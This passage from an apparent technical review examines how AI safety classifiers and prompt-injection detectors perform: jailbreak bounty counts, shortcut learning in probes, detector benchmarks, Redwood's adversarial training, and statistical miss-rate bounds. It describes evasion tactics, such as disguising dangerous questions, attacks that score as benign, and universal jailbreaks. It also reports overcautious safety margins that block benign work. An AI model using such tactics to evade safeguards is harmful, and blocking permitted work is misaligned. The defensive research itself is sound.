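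The final system refused slightly more traffic than the two before it, so its clearest advantage is that it uses less compute. Cunningham and colleagues also call it the most robust of the four, with one vulnerability in 198,000 queries, but the counts are too small to establish this. Red-teamers would have found at most one vulnerability about half the time if it were as vulnerable as the single exchange classifier, and about one time in nine even if it were as weak as the older design. There is stronger evidence that the newer designs as a group are better than the older one. Red-teamers found 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries against the newer designs, compared with 13 in 695,000 against the older one.

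Four methods found against the older design worked on all eight questions, as did one found against the exchange classifier. Participants found no such method against either two-stage system, and they spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final one. Experts outside the bounty programme used automated tools and considerable effort to find universal methods against the version with two language models.

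These counts show how often determined people succeeded per attempt. They do not measure recall, and most of the failed attempts may have been weak. The team also replaced four of the eight questions and changed the rewards between campaigns.

### The price of a cautious margin

In 2026 Anthropic made its thresholds much more cautious for its most capable public models. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Fable 5's classifiers triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average at launch. They cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities by training on its answers. An external bug bounty of more than 1,000 hours produced no universal jailbreak, although the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test.

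The 5% figure includes correct blocks, so it is an upper limit on disruption, not a false-positive rate (The Hacker News, 2026). The false-positive rate is probably close to 5%, though. If one session in 10,000 were harmful and the classifiers triggered in 5% of sessions, at most one trigger in 500 could be correct.

The 5% of sessions is also hard to compare with the earlier system's 0.05%, which is a share of queries and covers fewer subjects. If each session had 20 exchanges and triggers occurred at random, a rate of 5% per session would mean about 0.26% per exchange, five times the earlier rate.

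Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the policy as a "safety margin", which means deliberately blocking some requests that are probably benign so that a request has to look clearly safe to get through. The margin for Fable 5 was much larger than for any earlier model. A margin reduces misses, and it also gives some protection against jailbreaks, because a jailbreak that shifts the boundary slightly may unlock only requests inside the margin. In a later post, Anthropic says its cybersecurity classifiers still block a large fraction of low-risk requests that could help either attackers or defenders.

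After Amazon researchers reported a way around Anthropic's safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the method in more than 99% of cases. But the new classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

This margin is easier to defend because Fable 5 passes a flagged request to a less capable model (Claude Opus 4.8 at launch) and tells the user, instead of refusing. A false alarm therefore does less damage than a refusal would, which justifies a lower threshold. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Zvi Mowshowitz adds that without such safeguards, users would have had Opus all the time instead of in 5% of sessions. He accepts Anthropic's priority on avoiding misses but wants that share to fall to 1% and then 0.1%, since the vast majority of requests are not malicious.

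An average rate also hides which users are affected most. When Fable 5 launched, its safeguards blocked almost all biology queries. In Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, a reporter triggered a switch to the weaker model by asking "What is protein?", a fault that Anthropic soon fixed. People who test models were also badly affected. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* describes a set of tasks for agents on which the safeguards diverted some of Fable 5's work to Opus 4.8. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself, while the pass rate on diverted tasks was 17.6%. The combined rate of 22.0% implies that the safeguards diverted about 15% of the tasks, three times the average rate for sessions. The diverted tasks may also have been harder, so the gap does not measure exactly how much diversion lowered the pass rate.

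*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that an update in August cut biology-related switches to a weaker model by about 85% in the company's tests. Anthropic rewrote the rules that define harmful content, created new training data from them and retrained the classifier. Many of the earlier false alarms occurred because the old rules required it to block nearly everything in biology. If the training labels treated a question about lab results and one about virology as equally harmful, no change of threshold could have separated them. The classifier still blocks professional work in virology, toxicology and molecular design.

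When Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in September, Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) also reported 85% fewer interventions on medical and biology questions, so the two figures may describe the same improvement. In cybersecurity, Anthropic chose a wider margin because the new model was more capable. In the Fable 5.1 system card, Anthropic accepts that the classifiers will still block some benign uses. It reports fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, but the safeguards still trigger more readily than those of Claude Opus 5.

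Le Goff's *Claude Fable 5.2 réduit les faux positifs de 55 %* reports that Anthropic saw about 55% fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1 in early tests on three of its products. The figure counts all blocks, not only the false positives mentioned in the title. The drop could come from a classifier that better separates harmful from benign requests, from narrower rules, or from a higher threshold that also lets more harmful requests through. Telling these explanations apart would require the recall of both versions on the same harmful requests.

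## What do prompt-injection classifiers learn from their training labels?

A prompt-injection classifier trained with binary cross-entropy can lower its loss by using any feature that separates the injected texts in its training data from the benign ones, even if the feature has nothing to do with the planted instructions. For example, if the injected texts tend to be longer or to have a certain layout, the classifier can learn to rely on length or layout. Researchers call such features shortcuts.

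Suppose the injected and benign sets are equally large, and 95% of the injected texts and 5% of the benign ones contain a block of text between tags. A classifier that only checks for tags can score every text 0.95 or 0.05, which cuts the average loss from 0.69 to 0.20. That leaves less loss to reduce by learning about the instructions themselves. Each text this classifier gets right has a gradient of only 0.05 with respect to the logit, compared with 0.5 at a score of 0.5. The exceptions have a gradient of 0.95, but they make up only 5% of the texts, and there would be none if tags and injections always occurred together.

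Developers usually set aside part of their data for testing. In this example, the tags would predict the label equally well in the test data, so the classifier would still be right 95% of the time. Such a test can reveal that a classifier has memorised individual texts, but not that it has learned a pattern common to the whole collection. To detect the shortcut, a developer needs texts for which relying on the tags gives the wrong label, such as a harmless document with tags or an injection without them.

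### Seven numbers that nearly match a probe

*Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) found shortcuts of this kind in probes on six open models. The models worked as agents in AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates banking, office work, the chat service Slack and travel booking. In the usual test, a probe reads the model's activations just before each action. That moment is labeled "harmful" if the agent has just read a tool output containing an injection. The benign examples are the other such moments in the same attacked runs, so they come earlier or later in the conversation, and the agent has usually just read less text.

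To measure how well these differences alone predict the labels, Kale and Vishwanath fitted a logistic regression to seven numbers, without using the wording or the model's activations. Four describe the position in the conversation, such as the number of messages so far, and three are lengths, such as that of the latest tool output. This baseline reached an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98 on applications from its training data and 0.91 to 0.96 on new ones. The actual probes reached 0.97 to 1.00. A probe could therefore do well on the usual test without detecting injections.

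Testing on new applications did not expose the problem, probably because AgentDojo inserts injections in much the same way in all four applications. Real traffic may lack these regularities, so a probe that relies on them could fail there.

### Clean twins and look-alikes

Kale and Vishwanath built harmless test cases that share the attacks' incidental features. A clean twin comes from the same point in the conversation, in a run of the same task without the injection. A look-alike keeps the attack's formatting but replaces the request with a harmless notice, for example that a meeting has moved to Friday. The seven-number baseline reached an AUROC of only 0.65 to 0.75 at telling attacks from clean twins, and 0.59 to 0.65 for look-alikes.

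The researchers then added clean twins and look-alikes to the training data as benign examples, which they call matched negatives. They also added the other moments of the clean runs, and attacks without their formatting as harmful examples. The table shows how often the same type of probe flagged each kind of text at a threshold of 0.5 before and after these additions, as medians over the six models. The "harmless instructions" are requests to a human reader, such as to bring a laptop to a workshop, and none were in any probe's training data.

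| Text | Familiar applications, before | After | New applications, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean twins | 59% | 17% | 39% | 6% |
| Look-alikes | 95% | 11% | 81% | 10% |
| Harmless instructions | 81% | 33% | 58% | 15% |
| Attacks without formatting | 97% | 96% | 89% | 58% |

The probe design from earlier research did even worse on the original data, flagging 80% of clean twins and 98% of look-alikes in familiar applications.

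Clean twins and look-alikes reduce different kinds of false alarms. Adding only twins cut the probes' false alarms on twins from 57% to 22%, but the probes still flagged 89% of look-alikes. Adding only look-alikes cut false alarms on look-alikes from 96% to 12%, but the probes still flagged 37% of twins. Clean moments from other points in the conversation helped much less than the same number of twins, so the harmless examples had to come from the points where attacks occur. The new data also cut a simple word-count classifier's false alarms on look-alikes from 81% to 4%, so the formatting shortcut comes from the training data and not from the use of activations.

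The correction carries over poorly to other attack formats. All the look-alikes in training had the same format, and when Kale and Vishwanath put harmless notices into two other attack formats, the retrained probes still flagged 49% of them in familiar applications. AgentDojo also reuses one attacker account per application, such as a single bank account, so the probes may catch some attacks in familiar applications by recognising the account.

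In new applications, the retrained probes missed many more of the unformatted attacks. Results also varied widely between models. With the threshold set to flag 5% of clean twins, the probe caught 96% of formatted attacks on Qwen3-8B but only 31% on Qwen3.5-9B.

Whether retraining helps in a new application depends on where the operator measures false alarms when setting the threshold. With a threshold that flags 1% of normal tool outputs, retraining raises the share of successful attacks caught from 69% to 82% if the operator measures that 1% in the applications used for training, but lowers it from 82% to 74% if the operator measures it in the new application. A threshold this strict is already above the scores of most clean twins, so the shortcut causes few false alarms and removing it brings little benefit.

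### Fifteen detectors on agents' tool outputs

Companies often choose an injection detector by its score on a public benchmark. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) examined whether such scores predict performance inside an agent by testing fifteen released detectors on AgentDojo, τ-bench and BIPIA. τ-bench simulates customer service for a shop and an airline, and BIPIA is a collection of emails, tables and coding answers with instructions inserted into them.

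AgentDojo and τ-bench both include the correct sequence of tool calls for each task. Liu ran these calls without a language model or any attacks, so every tool output was known to be benign. Liu then planted attacks in the data, ran the same calls again, and labelled an output as injected if it differed from the clean version. Searching for the attack text would have missed some attacks, because AgentDojo changes line breaks when it formats an output. τ-bench has no built-in places for attacks, so Liu put them in product names, which a seller on an online marketplace could write.

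The table shows six of the detectors. False alarms are measured at each detector's default threshold. The other columns give the share of attacks caught at a false-positive rate of 1%, a strict setting suited to traffic where attacks are rare.

| Detector | Benign AgentDojo outputs flagged | AgentDojo attacks caught | τ-bench attacks caught | BIPIA attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
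| Prismor | 6.5% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
| Prompt Guard 1 | 31.9% | 9.5% | 2.9% | 36.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2, 86M | 0.6% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Prompt Guard 2, 22M | 0.0% | 60.9% | 60.8% | 31.7% |

PIGuard was the best of the fifteen on BIPIA but one of the worst on AgentDojo. At its default threshold, it caught about 74% of the AgentDojo attacks, but some benign outputs scored higher than almost all of the attacks. For example, a message confirming a password change scored 1.00. If an operator dropped every flagged output, PIGuard's false alarms would block about 60% of AgentDojo's tasks even with no attacks.

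Liu found almost no rank correlation (0.01) between detectors' performance on BIPIA and on AgentDojo, and even between the two agent benchmarks the correlation was only 0.28. False-positive rates were more consistent, with a correlation of 0.67. Akinrele and Gowda (2026) also found, in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, that the best type of detector changed from one test set to another.

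PIGuard's published training data largely explains its BIPIA score. The data contains 1,116 BIPIA inputs, which include 65 of the 75 text attacks in the half of BIPIA meant for training. Liu's main test used only attacks from the other half, none of which appear in PIGuard's data. Excluding the training half lowered PIGuard's detection rate only from 97.9% to 95.1%. The unseen attacks came from the same generator as those in the training half and appeared in the same kinds of emails, tables and coding answers.

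Liu also checked whether a detector does better on attack text it has seen in training. PIGuard's training data contained 53 of the 62 attack instructions used in τ-bench, but as short prompts rather than inside tool outputs. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the tool outputs containing those instructions and 55.8% of those containing the other nine. A large benefit from having seen the instructions is therefore unlikely, though nine unseen instructions are too few to rule out a modest one.

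Horizon-Labs, which was trained on documents and tool outputs with planted instructions, did best on both agent benchmarks. Liu found no verbatim overlap between its training data and any of the attacks, and concludes that a detector works on inputs that resemble its training inputs in form. This conclusion is based mainly on these two detectors, because the other detectors' developers have not published enough to audit. Prompt Guard 2 does not fully fit the conclusion, because it did fairly well on both agent benchmarks although its documentation mentions no training on agents' tool outputs.

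### Do hard negatives help with benign text from new sources?

The usual remedy for false alarms is to add hard negatives to the training data. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) tested how far the benefit extends. They trained two encoders, DeBERTa-v3 and DistilBERT, on 27,093 prompts, about half of them injections, and tested them on benign prompts about security, system prompts and similar topics. Of these benign prompts, 600 were written for the benchmark and 872 came from public collections of chats and instructions. They then retrained both encoders with 419 additional hard negatives, which resembled the 600 written prompts but did not overlap with them.

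| Benign prompts flagged | DeBERTa-v3, before | After | DistilBERT, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written for the benchmark | 48.1% | 0.1% | 48.4% | 1.2% |
| From public collections | 31.4% | 31.0% | 46.1% | 39.0% |

The hard negatives almost eliminated false alarms on the written prompts but reduced them little on prompts from public collections. DistilBERT's drop on public prompts could be due to chance, because results varied widely across the five training runs. DeBERTa-v3 had an F1 score of about 0.99 on ordinary held-out data both before and after the hard negatives were added, so that test showed neither the false alarms nor how little the hard negatives helped on public prompts.

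Using more hard negatives of the same kind did not help either, as Shire and Kim saw no downward trend in false alarms on public prompts between 100 and 419 examples. Changing the threshold could not solve the problem, because DeBERTa-v3 gave 32% of the benign security prompts a score of at least 0.9 before retraining. No threshold brought false alarms on the public prompts down to 10% while keeping the F1 score at 0.95 or above.

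A word-count classifier in the same study suggests that the errors come from treating certain words as signs of an attack. It gave large positive weights to words such as "disregard", "directives" and "hidden", and about 23% of the public prompts contained words associated with overriding instructions. A request for help writing a system prompt that resists hijacking scored 0.85. Shire and Kim could not inspect the encoders in the same way, but the encoders made similar errors.

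These rates do not apply to ordinary traffic, because Shire and Kim selected the public prompts by topic. They did not try adding hard negatives from the public collections, which might have worked better.

Hashmi, Patel and Yin (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling*, trained a word-count classifier on BIPIA and a large set of attacks on email assistants. The classifier flagged 65.2% of the prompts in NotInject, a set of 339 benign prompts containing words that often occur in attacks. After they added NotInject examples to the training data, it flagged only 0.6% of the held-out ones, and its F1 score on BIPIA fell slightly, from 0.770 to 0.730. When they instead adjusted the threshold to bring the false-positive rate on NotInject down to about 5%, recall on BIPIA's attacks was only 36.9%.

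Training on hard negatives can therefore work much better than moving the threshold. But the test prompts came from the same collection as the added training examples, so the result is comparable to Shire and Kim's success with written prompts. We can't infer from it how the classifier would label benign emails from other sources.

Hashmi and colleagues also built a fuller system that compares the user's request with the instructions in an email. At a strict threshold, it flagged 2% of NotInject but caught only 2.3% of the attacks in an NVIDIA collection left out of its training data. Another version with a lenient threshold caught all of those attacks but flagged 28% of NotInject. Classifiers can also do poorly on later attacks from a source they were trained on. One classifier in the study predicted whether an attack would make the assistant use a tool. Its F1 score was 0.53 on a random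 split of data from an attack competition, but 0.08 when it was trained on the competition's first phase and tested on the second.

Kale and Vishwanath's results on new sources are more encouraging. False alarms on clean twins and look-alikes stayed low in new applications, although those look-alikes had the same formatting as the ones in training. In all three studies, the clearest gains were on benign texts that closely resembled the added examples.

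### The energy penalty in Prompt Guard 2

Meta tried to reduce false alarms on unfamiliar text by changing the loss. Meta's *Llama-Prompt-Guard-2-86M*, the documentation for the larger Prompt Guard 2 model, describes training with cross-entropy plus a penalty on benign prompts that have a large negative energy. If the model's head produces the number *a* for malicious and *c* for benign, the standard definition of energy is

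*E* = −ln(e^*a* + e^*c*)

which is roughly minus the larger of the two numbers. Cross-entropy depends only on the difference *a* − *c*, so adding 10 to both numbers leaves it unchanged but lowers the energy by 10.

Meta says it aims to keep the model from overfitting to the benign texts in its training data. A model that learns many details of those texts can give them a very high *c*. An unfamiliar benign text lacks these details, so it may look suspicious by comparison. Suppose a benign prompt has *a* = 0 and *c* = 10. Reducing *c* to 5 would raise the cross-entropy from almost zero to only 0.007, but it would halve the size of the energy. Even a mild penalty on the energy's size can therefore outweigh the small reduction in cross-entropy from a larger *c*.

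*LlamaFirewall* (2025), which also covers Prompt Guard 2, presents the change as a penalty on overconfident benign predictions that should improve calibration. A penalty on energy alone would not guarantee less overconfidence, because the model could stay just as confident by lowering *a* instead of raising *c*. For example, *a* = −5 and *c* = 5 give the same near-zero score as *a* = 0 and *c* = 10, but the energy is about −5 instead of −10. Meta describes the penalty only in words, so its formula may limit confidence in another way.

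On Meta's private test set of unfamiliar data, recall at a 1% false-positive rate rose from 21.2% for Prompt Guard 1 to 97.5% for the larger Prompt Guard 2 model. Meta credits the new loss, but the company also expanded the training data and narrowed the task. Prompt Guard 1 had a separate label for injections in a broad sense, which caused too many false alarms because the detector had no information about what the user wanted. Prompt Guard 2 is meant to flag only explicit attempts to override earlier instructions. Meta does not report a comparison in which only the loss changed, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the new loss.

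Liu independently confirmed the improvement on agents' tool outputs. Compared with Prompt Guard 1, the larger new model raised far fewer false alarms and caught about seven times as many AgentDojo attacks at a 1% false-positive rate. But it caught only 10.4% of BIPIA attacks, while the older model caught 36.0%. The narrower definition may explain this, because many BIPIA attacks insert another request without telling the model to ignore anything. In Shire and Kim's tests, the new model flagged 15% of the benign security prompts, less than half the rate of the encoders they had trained. However, it caught only 37% of the injections in their ordinary test set.

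Meta recommends fine-tuning Prompt Guard 2 on data from the application where it will run, but this can introduce new shortcuts. In an experiment in *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026), as fine-tuning made the model better at catching attacks hidden in Wikipedia text, its false-positive rate on harmless Wikipedia text rose from 0% to 47%. The rate stayed at or below 3% on every other kind of surrounding text. The model had apparently learned to treat some features of the Wikipedia text as signs of an attack.

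### Attacks that score as almost certainly benign

A detector's misses are more dangerous when their attack scores are very low, because an operator may take that as evidence of safety. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) examined the scores of attacks missed by both Prompt Guard 2 models and an older detector, ProtectAI v2. For each detector, Biswas chose a threshold that flagged 1% of benign standalone prompts, then used it unchanged on other kinds of text. Miss rates ranged from 1% to 97%, but the detectors' average probability of "benign" on missed attacks was always between 0.99 and 1.00.

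The thresholds account for much of this pattern. They were only 0.004, 0.021 and 0.028, so the average probability of "benign" on missed attacks had to be at least about 0.97.

The scores of all attacks, caught or missed, are better evidence of overconfidence. When Biswas placed scams or misinformation in emails and tables, the larger Prompt Guard 2 model gave these attacks an average score of about 0.09. With an average that low, the model would miss at least four fifths of them at a threshold of 0.5. Instructions that only changed the form of the answer, such as its language, averaged 0.003.

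The usual measure of calibration, averaged over a whole test set, can look good even when the scores on attacks are badly wrong. For the scams and misinformation, the gap between scores and correct labels was 0.907 on the attacks, but the calibration error over the whole test set was 0.062 because only 60 of the 838 texts were attacks. If attacks made up 0.1% of a test set, scoring them all zero would add at most 0.001 to the overall calibration error.

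Biswas also varied whether an instruction was harmful in content and whether it stood alone or inside a document. For the larger Prompt Guard 2 model, harmful instructions averaged a score of 0.105 alone and 0.072 inside a document, while harmless-sounding ones averaged 0.001 alone and 0.005 inside a document. Biswas concludes that the model responds to harmful content rather than to instructions that appear where they don't belong. Meta's definition of "malicious" does not depend on harmfulness, so the model may have learned to associate the two from training data in which attempts to override instructions often came with harmful requests. The definition also explains some of the low scores. An instruction to answer in another language does not explicitly override anything, so a detector trained on Meta's labels may be correct to pass it, even though an operator would want to stop it.

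Near-zero scores are a particular problem in two-stage systems, because an attack that scores 0.003 would usually never reach the second stage. The attacks that the larger Prompt Guard 2 model missed were also about as effective as those it caught, with both groups succeeding roughly 40% of the time when Biswas ran them on two small chat models with no other defence. Kale and Vishwanath's probes did better on this measure, since in new applications four of the six agents had obeyed a far smaller share of the attacks that the probes missed than of those they caught.

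## Can a classifier catch a harm it has barely seen, and can anyone verify that it does?

Binary cross-entropy training minimises the average loss across all examples, so a kind of harm with few examples has little effect on it. Suppose a training set has 100,000 exchanges, half of them harmful, and 50 of the harmful ones concern a particular nerve agent. If the classifier gives those 50 a 0.01 probability of being harmful and has an average loss of 0.050 on everything else, its overall loss is 0.052. Raising that probability to 0.99 for all 50 would lower the overall loss only to 0.050, which a developer could easily mistake for random variation between training runs.

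Recall also barely changes when the classifier misses the rare harm. If the nerve agent again makes up 1 in 1,000 of the harmful examples, a test with 10,000 harmful examples contains ten about it. A classifier that catches 95% of the others has a recall of 95.0% if it catches all ten and 94.9% if it misses all ten. That 0.1-point difference is smaller than the variation due to chance, which is typically about 0.2 points on a test of this size.

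Each of the 50 missed examples still has a large gradient, so a flexible classifier may well learn them. A harm with no training examples adds nothing to the loss, whatever score the classifier would give it, so its score depends entirely on what the classifier learned from other texts.

Classifiers can sometimes work well on harms left out of their training data. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* tests an encoder retrained without any prompts from four randomly chosen risk topics. On three of the four, it did about as well as the version trained on all topics, but its accuracy on copyright violations fell to 62.2%. The training loss could not have shown which topic would fail, because none of the four contributed to it. All the prompts came from one dataset, so an unfamiliar harm from a new source would be a harder test.

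### Redwood Research's injury classifier

*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes an attempt by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to build a classifier that would almost never miss a harmful output. The researchers chose a simple harm that non-experts could recognise. A language model read three sentences of a story and wrote a fourth, and the classifier had to reject the new sentence if it introduced an injury to a character. Anything at least as bad as a bruise or a cut counted, including illness and death.

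The initial training set had 166,210 story excerpts with continuations, mostly based on fan fiction, and about 10% were injurious. Injuries are rarer than that in ordinary continuations, so the team searched for likely ones, for example by looking for text that mentioned "sliced" and a weapon but no food. Contractors labelled each continuation as injurious, non-injurious or "Unsure". The team counted "Unsure" as injurious to make the classifier cautious, and repeated injurious examples up to five times in training. A preliminary experiment suggested that the repetition helped, but the effect was not statistically significant.

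The team then ran three rounds of adversarial training, which means searching for inputs that a model gets wrong and training on them. Contractors first wrote injurious texts that the classifier scored below 5%. The language model GPT-3 then paraphrased these texts. In the last round, contractors used a tool that highlighted the words that most affected the score and suggested replacements that would lower it. The 18,910 labelled texts from the three rounds replaced the same number of ordinary ones in the training data.

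The team set the threshold as low as they could without making the filtered stories noticeably worse. It ended up near 0.2%, so the system rejected a continuation even if the classifier gave it only a 0.3% probability of being injurious. The table compares the classifiers before and after adversarial training.

| | Before | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 0.174% | 0.18% |
| Injurious test continuations missed | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |
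| Harmless test continuations rejected | 25.5% | 24.5% |
| Average time to find a failure by hand | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Average time to find a failure with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |

The 2,447 injurious continuations came from a random test set of 100,033. On this ordinary text, the classifier missed very little even before adversarial training, because its threshold was so low that it also rejected a quarter of harmless text. That rejection rate was acceptable because the story model could write another sentence, but a chatbot that refused a quarter of harmless questions would be useless to many of its users.

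Adversarial training roughly doubled the time contractors needed to find a failure, but they still found one in under half an hour with the tool. The remaining failures seemed milder. In the worst of ten sampled texts that fooled the first classifier, a character had lost a hand. In a similar sample for the final classifier, the worst text only implied that a character's father had died. However, when the researchers themselves attacked the classifiers with different tactics, they produced failures with direct injuries, so the contractors' results understate how bad the remaining failures could be. Part of the improvement may have come from the classifier learning to recognise the style of the contractors' rewrites.

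The experiment did not show that adversarial training reduces misses on ordinary text. There were two misses before the training and two after, and the test was too small to detect anything but a large change. The experiment also did not show that the approach would work for harms that are harder to recognise or for systems where false alarms matter more.

Ziegler and colleagues also considered whether cross-entropy was the wrong loss. Cross-entropy rewards raising an injurious text's score from 1% to 2% as much as raising it from 50% to 100%, although only the first change matters at a threshold of 2%. They tried squared error and several losses designed to focus on the threshold, but the classifiers behaved much the same. They did not collect rigorous data, so this is only weak evidence that a different loss would not have helped.

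### How many examples a low miss rate requires

If a classifier's true miss rate is *m* and a test contains *n* independent harmful examples, the chance of seeing no misses is (1 − *m*)^*n*. The highest miss rate that would still give a clean result 5% of the time is

*m* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

because −ln 0.05 is almost exactly 3. We can therefore say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below about 3/*n*. Drug regulators use the same "rule of 3" to limit the risk of a side effect that never occurred in a trial, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains.

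When a test does produce misses, the bound (called the Clopper–Pearson bound) is the miss rate at which that many or fewer would occur 5% of the time. The table gives the bound for a test as large as Redwood's and the number of harmful examples needed to support a miss rate of 1 in 10,000.

| Misses in the test | Upper bound with 2,447 examples | Examples needed for 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.12% | 30,000 |
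| 1 | 0.19% | 47,000 |
| 2 | 0.26% | 63,000 |
| 3 | 0.32% | 78,000 |

Redwood's classifier missed 0.08% of the injurious test continuations, or about 1 in 1,200, but the true rate could be 0.26%, or about 1 in 390. To support a miss rate of 1 in 10,000, the team would have needed at least 12 times as many injurious examples, or about 30,000. Only 2.4% of its random continuations were injurious, so it would have had to label about 1.2 million to find that many. If one exchange in 10,000 were harmful, finding 30,000 harmful ones by random sampling would take 300 million exchanges.

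Even a good classifier will often fail such a test. If its true miss rate is 1 in 30,000, it has only a 37% chance of classifying 30,000 harmful examples without a miss. The labels also have to be extremely accurate, because harmless texts wrongly labelled harmful would look like misses. Redwood's labellers disagreed on 0.39% of the ordinary test texts and 10.2% of the adversarial ones. A third person settled these cases, but any remaining errors could easily outnumber the misses that a 1-in-10,000 test is meant to detect.

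The number of harmful items that reach users depends on how often the model produces them as well as how often the classifier misses them. Ziegler and colleagues estimated that about 2 in 100,000 of the final system's accepted continuations were injurious, largely because the story model rarely wrote injuries. A similar figure for a chatbot would be reassuring about accidental harm, but much less so about users who are trying to get something dangerous.

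### Why the bound does not cover new harms or adversaries

The bound applies to the average miss rate on the distribution the test examples came from. Suppose a classifier catches all 30,000 harmful examples in a test, and 30 of them concern the nerve agent. The overall bound is 1 in 10,000, but the bound for the nerve agent alone is about 10%. With only ten such examples, it would be 26%. The test gives no bound for a kind of harm with no examples.

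Examples must also be independent. A developer could turn 300 attacks into 30,000 test examples by paraphrasing each one 100 times. If the classifier tends to catch or miss all versions of an attack together, the test is closer to one with 300 examples, for which the bound is 1%.

The assumption fails completely against an attacker, who chooses texts to get past the classifier. Redwood's final classifier missed about 1 in 1,200 injuries in ordinary text, yet a contractor could find a miss in 26 minutes. An attacker may succeed just by trying many times. If each of 10,000 different attempts has an independent 1-in-10,000 chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%.

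*Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails* (Jawad, Landeau and colleagues, 2026) uses the Clopper–Pearson bound to certify a limit on missed attacks. Its guardrails are general language models given written instructions to block or allow a text, not classifiers trained on labels. In the simpler of its two methods, a program writes 20 versions of the instructions and tests each on separate labelled examples. It keeps the versions whose bound is below a chosen limit and selects the one that allows the most benign texts.

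Testing 20 versions gives 20 chances of a lucky result, so the method divides the permitted 10% chance of error by 20, which makes each bound more conservative. One dataset had only 149 attacks for certification, so even a version that caught all of them would have a bound of 3.5%. The same risk of a lucky result arises if a developer tries many thresholds or classifiers on one test set and reports only the best.

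The certified limits were 10%, 20% and 30%, far above 1 in 10,000. The method seems reliable within that range. When the team split one dataset at random 50 times, every certified version stayed below its limit on new test data. At the 10% limit, the simpler method could not certify any version in three of the four combinations of model and prompt-injection dataset.

Jawad and colleagues state that a change in the mix of attacks, the users or the judge model can invalidate the certificate, and that it does not cover adaptive attackers. They did test an attacker who could submit up to 100 variants of each attack. One set of instructions optimised for average performance let at least one variant through for 80% of the attacks, compared with at most 7% for a version certified at 10%. This test used only 30 attacks, so 7% is about two failures, which would be compatible with a true rate of about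 20%.

### Where the missing examples can come from

If harmful examples are too rare to collect, a developer can have a language model write them. Anthropic did this in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), the predecessor of *Constitutional Classifiers++*. The researchers began with a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. Their chemical-weapons example lists explaining high-school chemistry as permitted and purifying restricted chemicals as forbidden.

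A model without the usual training to refuse wrote questions for each item on the lists, then wrote harmful and harmless answers. The team filtered out accidental refusals and multiplied the remaining examples by translating and rewording them and adding known jailbreaks. The team also gave the model descriptions of jailbreak techniques and asked it to invent new attacks. When Anthropic finds a gap, it can add a line to the constitution and generate new examples without waiting for real ones.

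The team tested the classifiers on 5,681 jailbreak attempts whose techniques were absent from the data augmentation used in training. The protected system refused more than 95% of them, compared with 14% without classifiers. This is good evidence that the classifiers can recognise familiar requests when they are disguised in new ways. But all the attempts concerned ten questions about chemical weapons, so the result is much weaker evidence about other questions, even within chemistry.

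Synthetic data cannot cover a harm nobody thought to include in the policy. It may also miss phrasings that the generating model would not produce. In a public test of an earlier version, some of the most successful participants rewrote dangerous questions to look innocent, for example by replacing the name of a toxin with "protein". The classifier may also learn features of machine-written text that real attacks lack.

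Adversarial search looks for the classifier's mistakes, which makes each example more informative. It covers only the tactics the searchers try, as Redwood's researchers showed when they found worse failures than their contractors had. It also becomes harder to automate as the classifier improves. Redwood tried to train a language model to write adversarial examples, but without a reliable automatic way to judge them, the model often produced harmless texts that one classifier had wrongly flagged. A successful search also doesn't show how often a failure would occur in use, because the searchers deliberately avoid typical texts.

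Active sampling selects items from real traffic that the classifier is likely to learn most from, such as those with high or uncertain scores, and sends them to people to label. Sharma and colleagues credit Markov and colleagues (2023) with identifying its value for training moderation systems. In the earlier stream, where 100 in a million exchanges are harmful, a random sample of 10,000 would contain about one harmful exchange. A classifier with 95% recall and a 1% false-positive rate would flag roughly 10,000 exchanges, of which 95 would be harmful.

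The five harmful exchanges that this classifier missed are the most useful ones to train it on, but sampling by score would hardly ever select them if their scores are close to zero. Reviewers who read another 10,000 unflagged exchanges at random would have only a 5% chance of finding any of the five. User reports and a second detector of a different design can help find them. But traffic contains no examples of a harm that nobody has attempted yet.

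The three methods complement one another. A written policy can provide examples before an attack happens, adversarial search can find weaknesses within the policy, and traffic can reveal requests that neither the policy's writers nor the searchers expected. To verify the classifier, a developer also needs a separate test set that represents the traffic it is meant to screen, because examples chosen for their difficulty give a biased estimate of the miss rate.

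### Forecasting behaviour too rare to observe

Some researchers try to estimate how likely rare failures are without waiting for them to occur. A model can answer the same query differently each time, so *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) defines a query's elicitation probability as the chance that a sampled answer shows the unwanted behaviour. This probability can be measurable even if the model has behaved well every time someone tried the query.

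Let *Q*(*n*) be the elicitation probability that only one query in *n* exceeds. The team found that, for large *n*,

−ln(−ln *Q*(*n*)) ≈ *c* + *d* ln *n*

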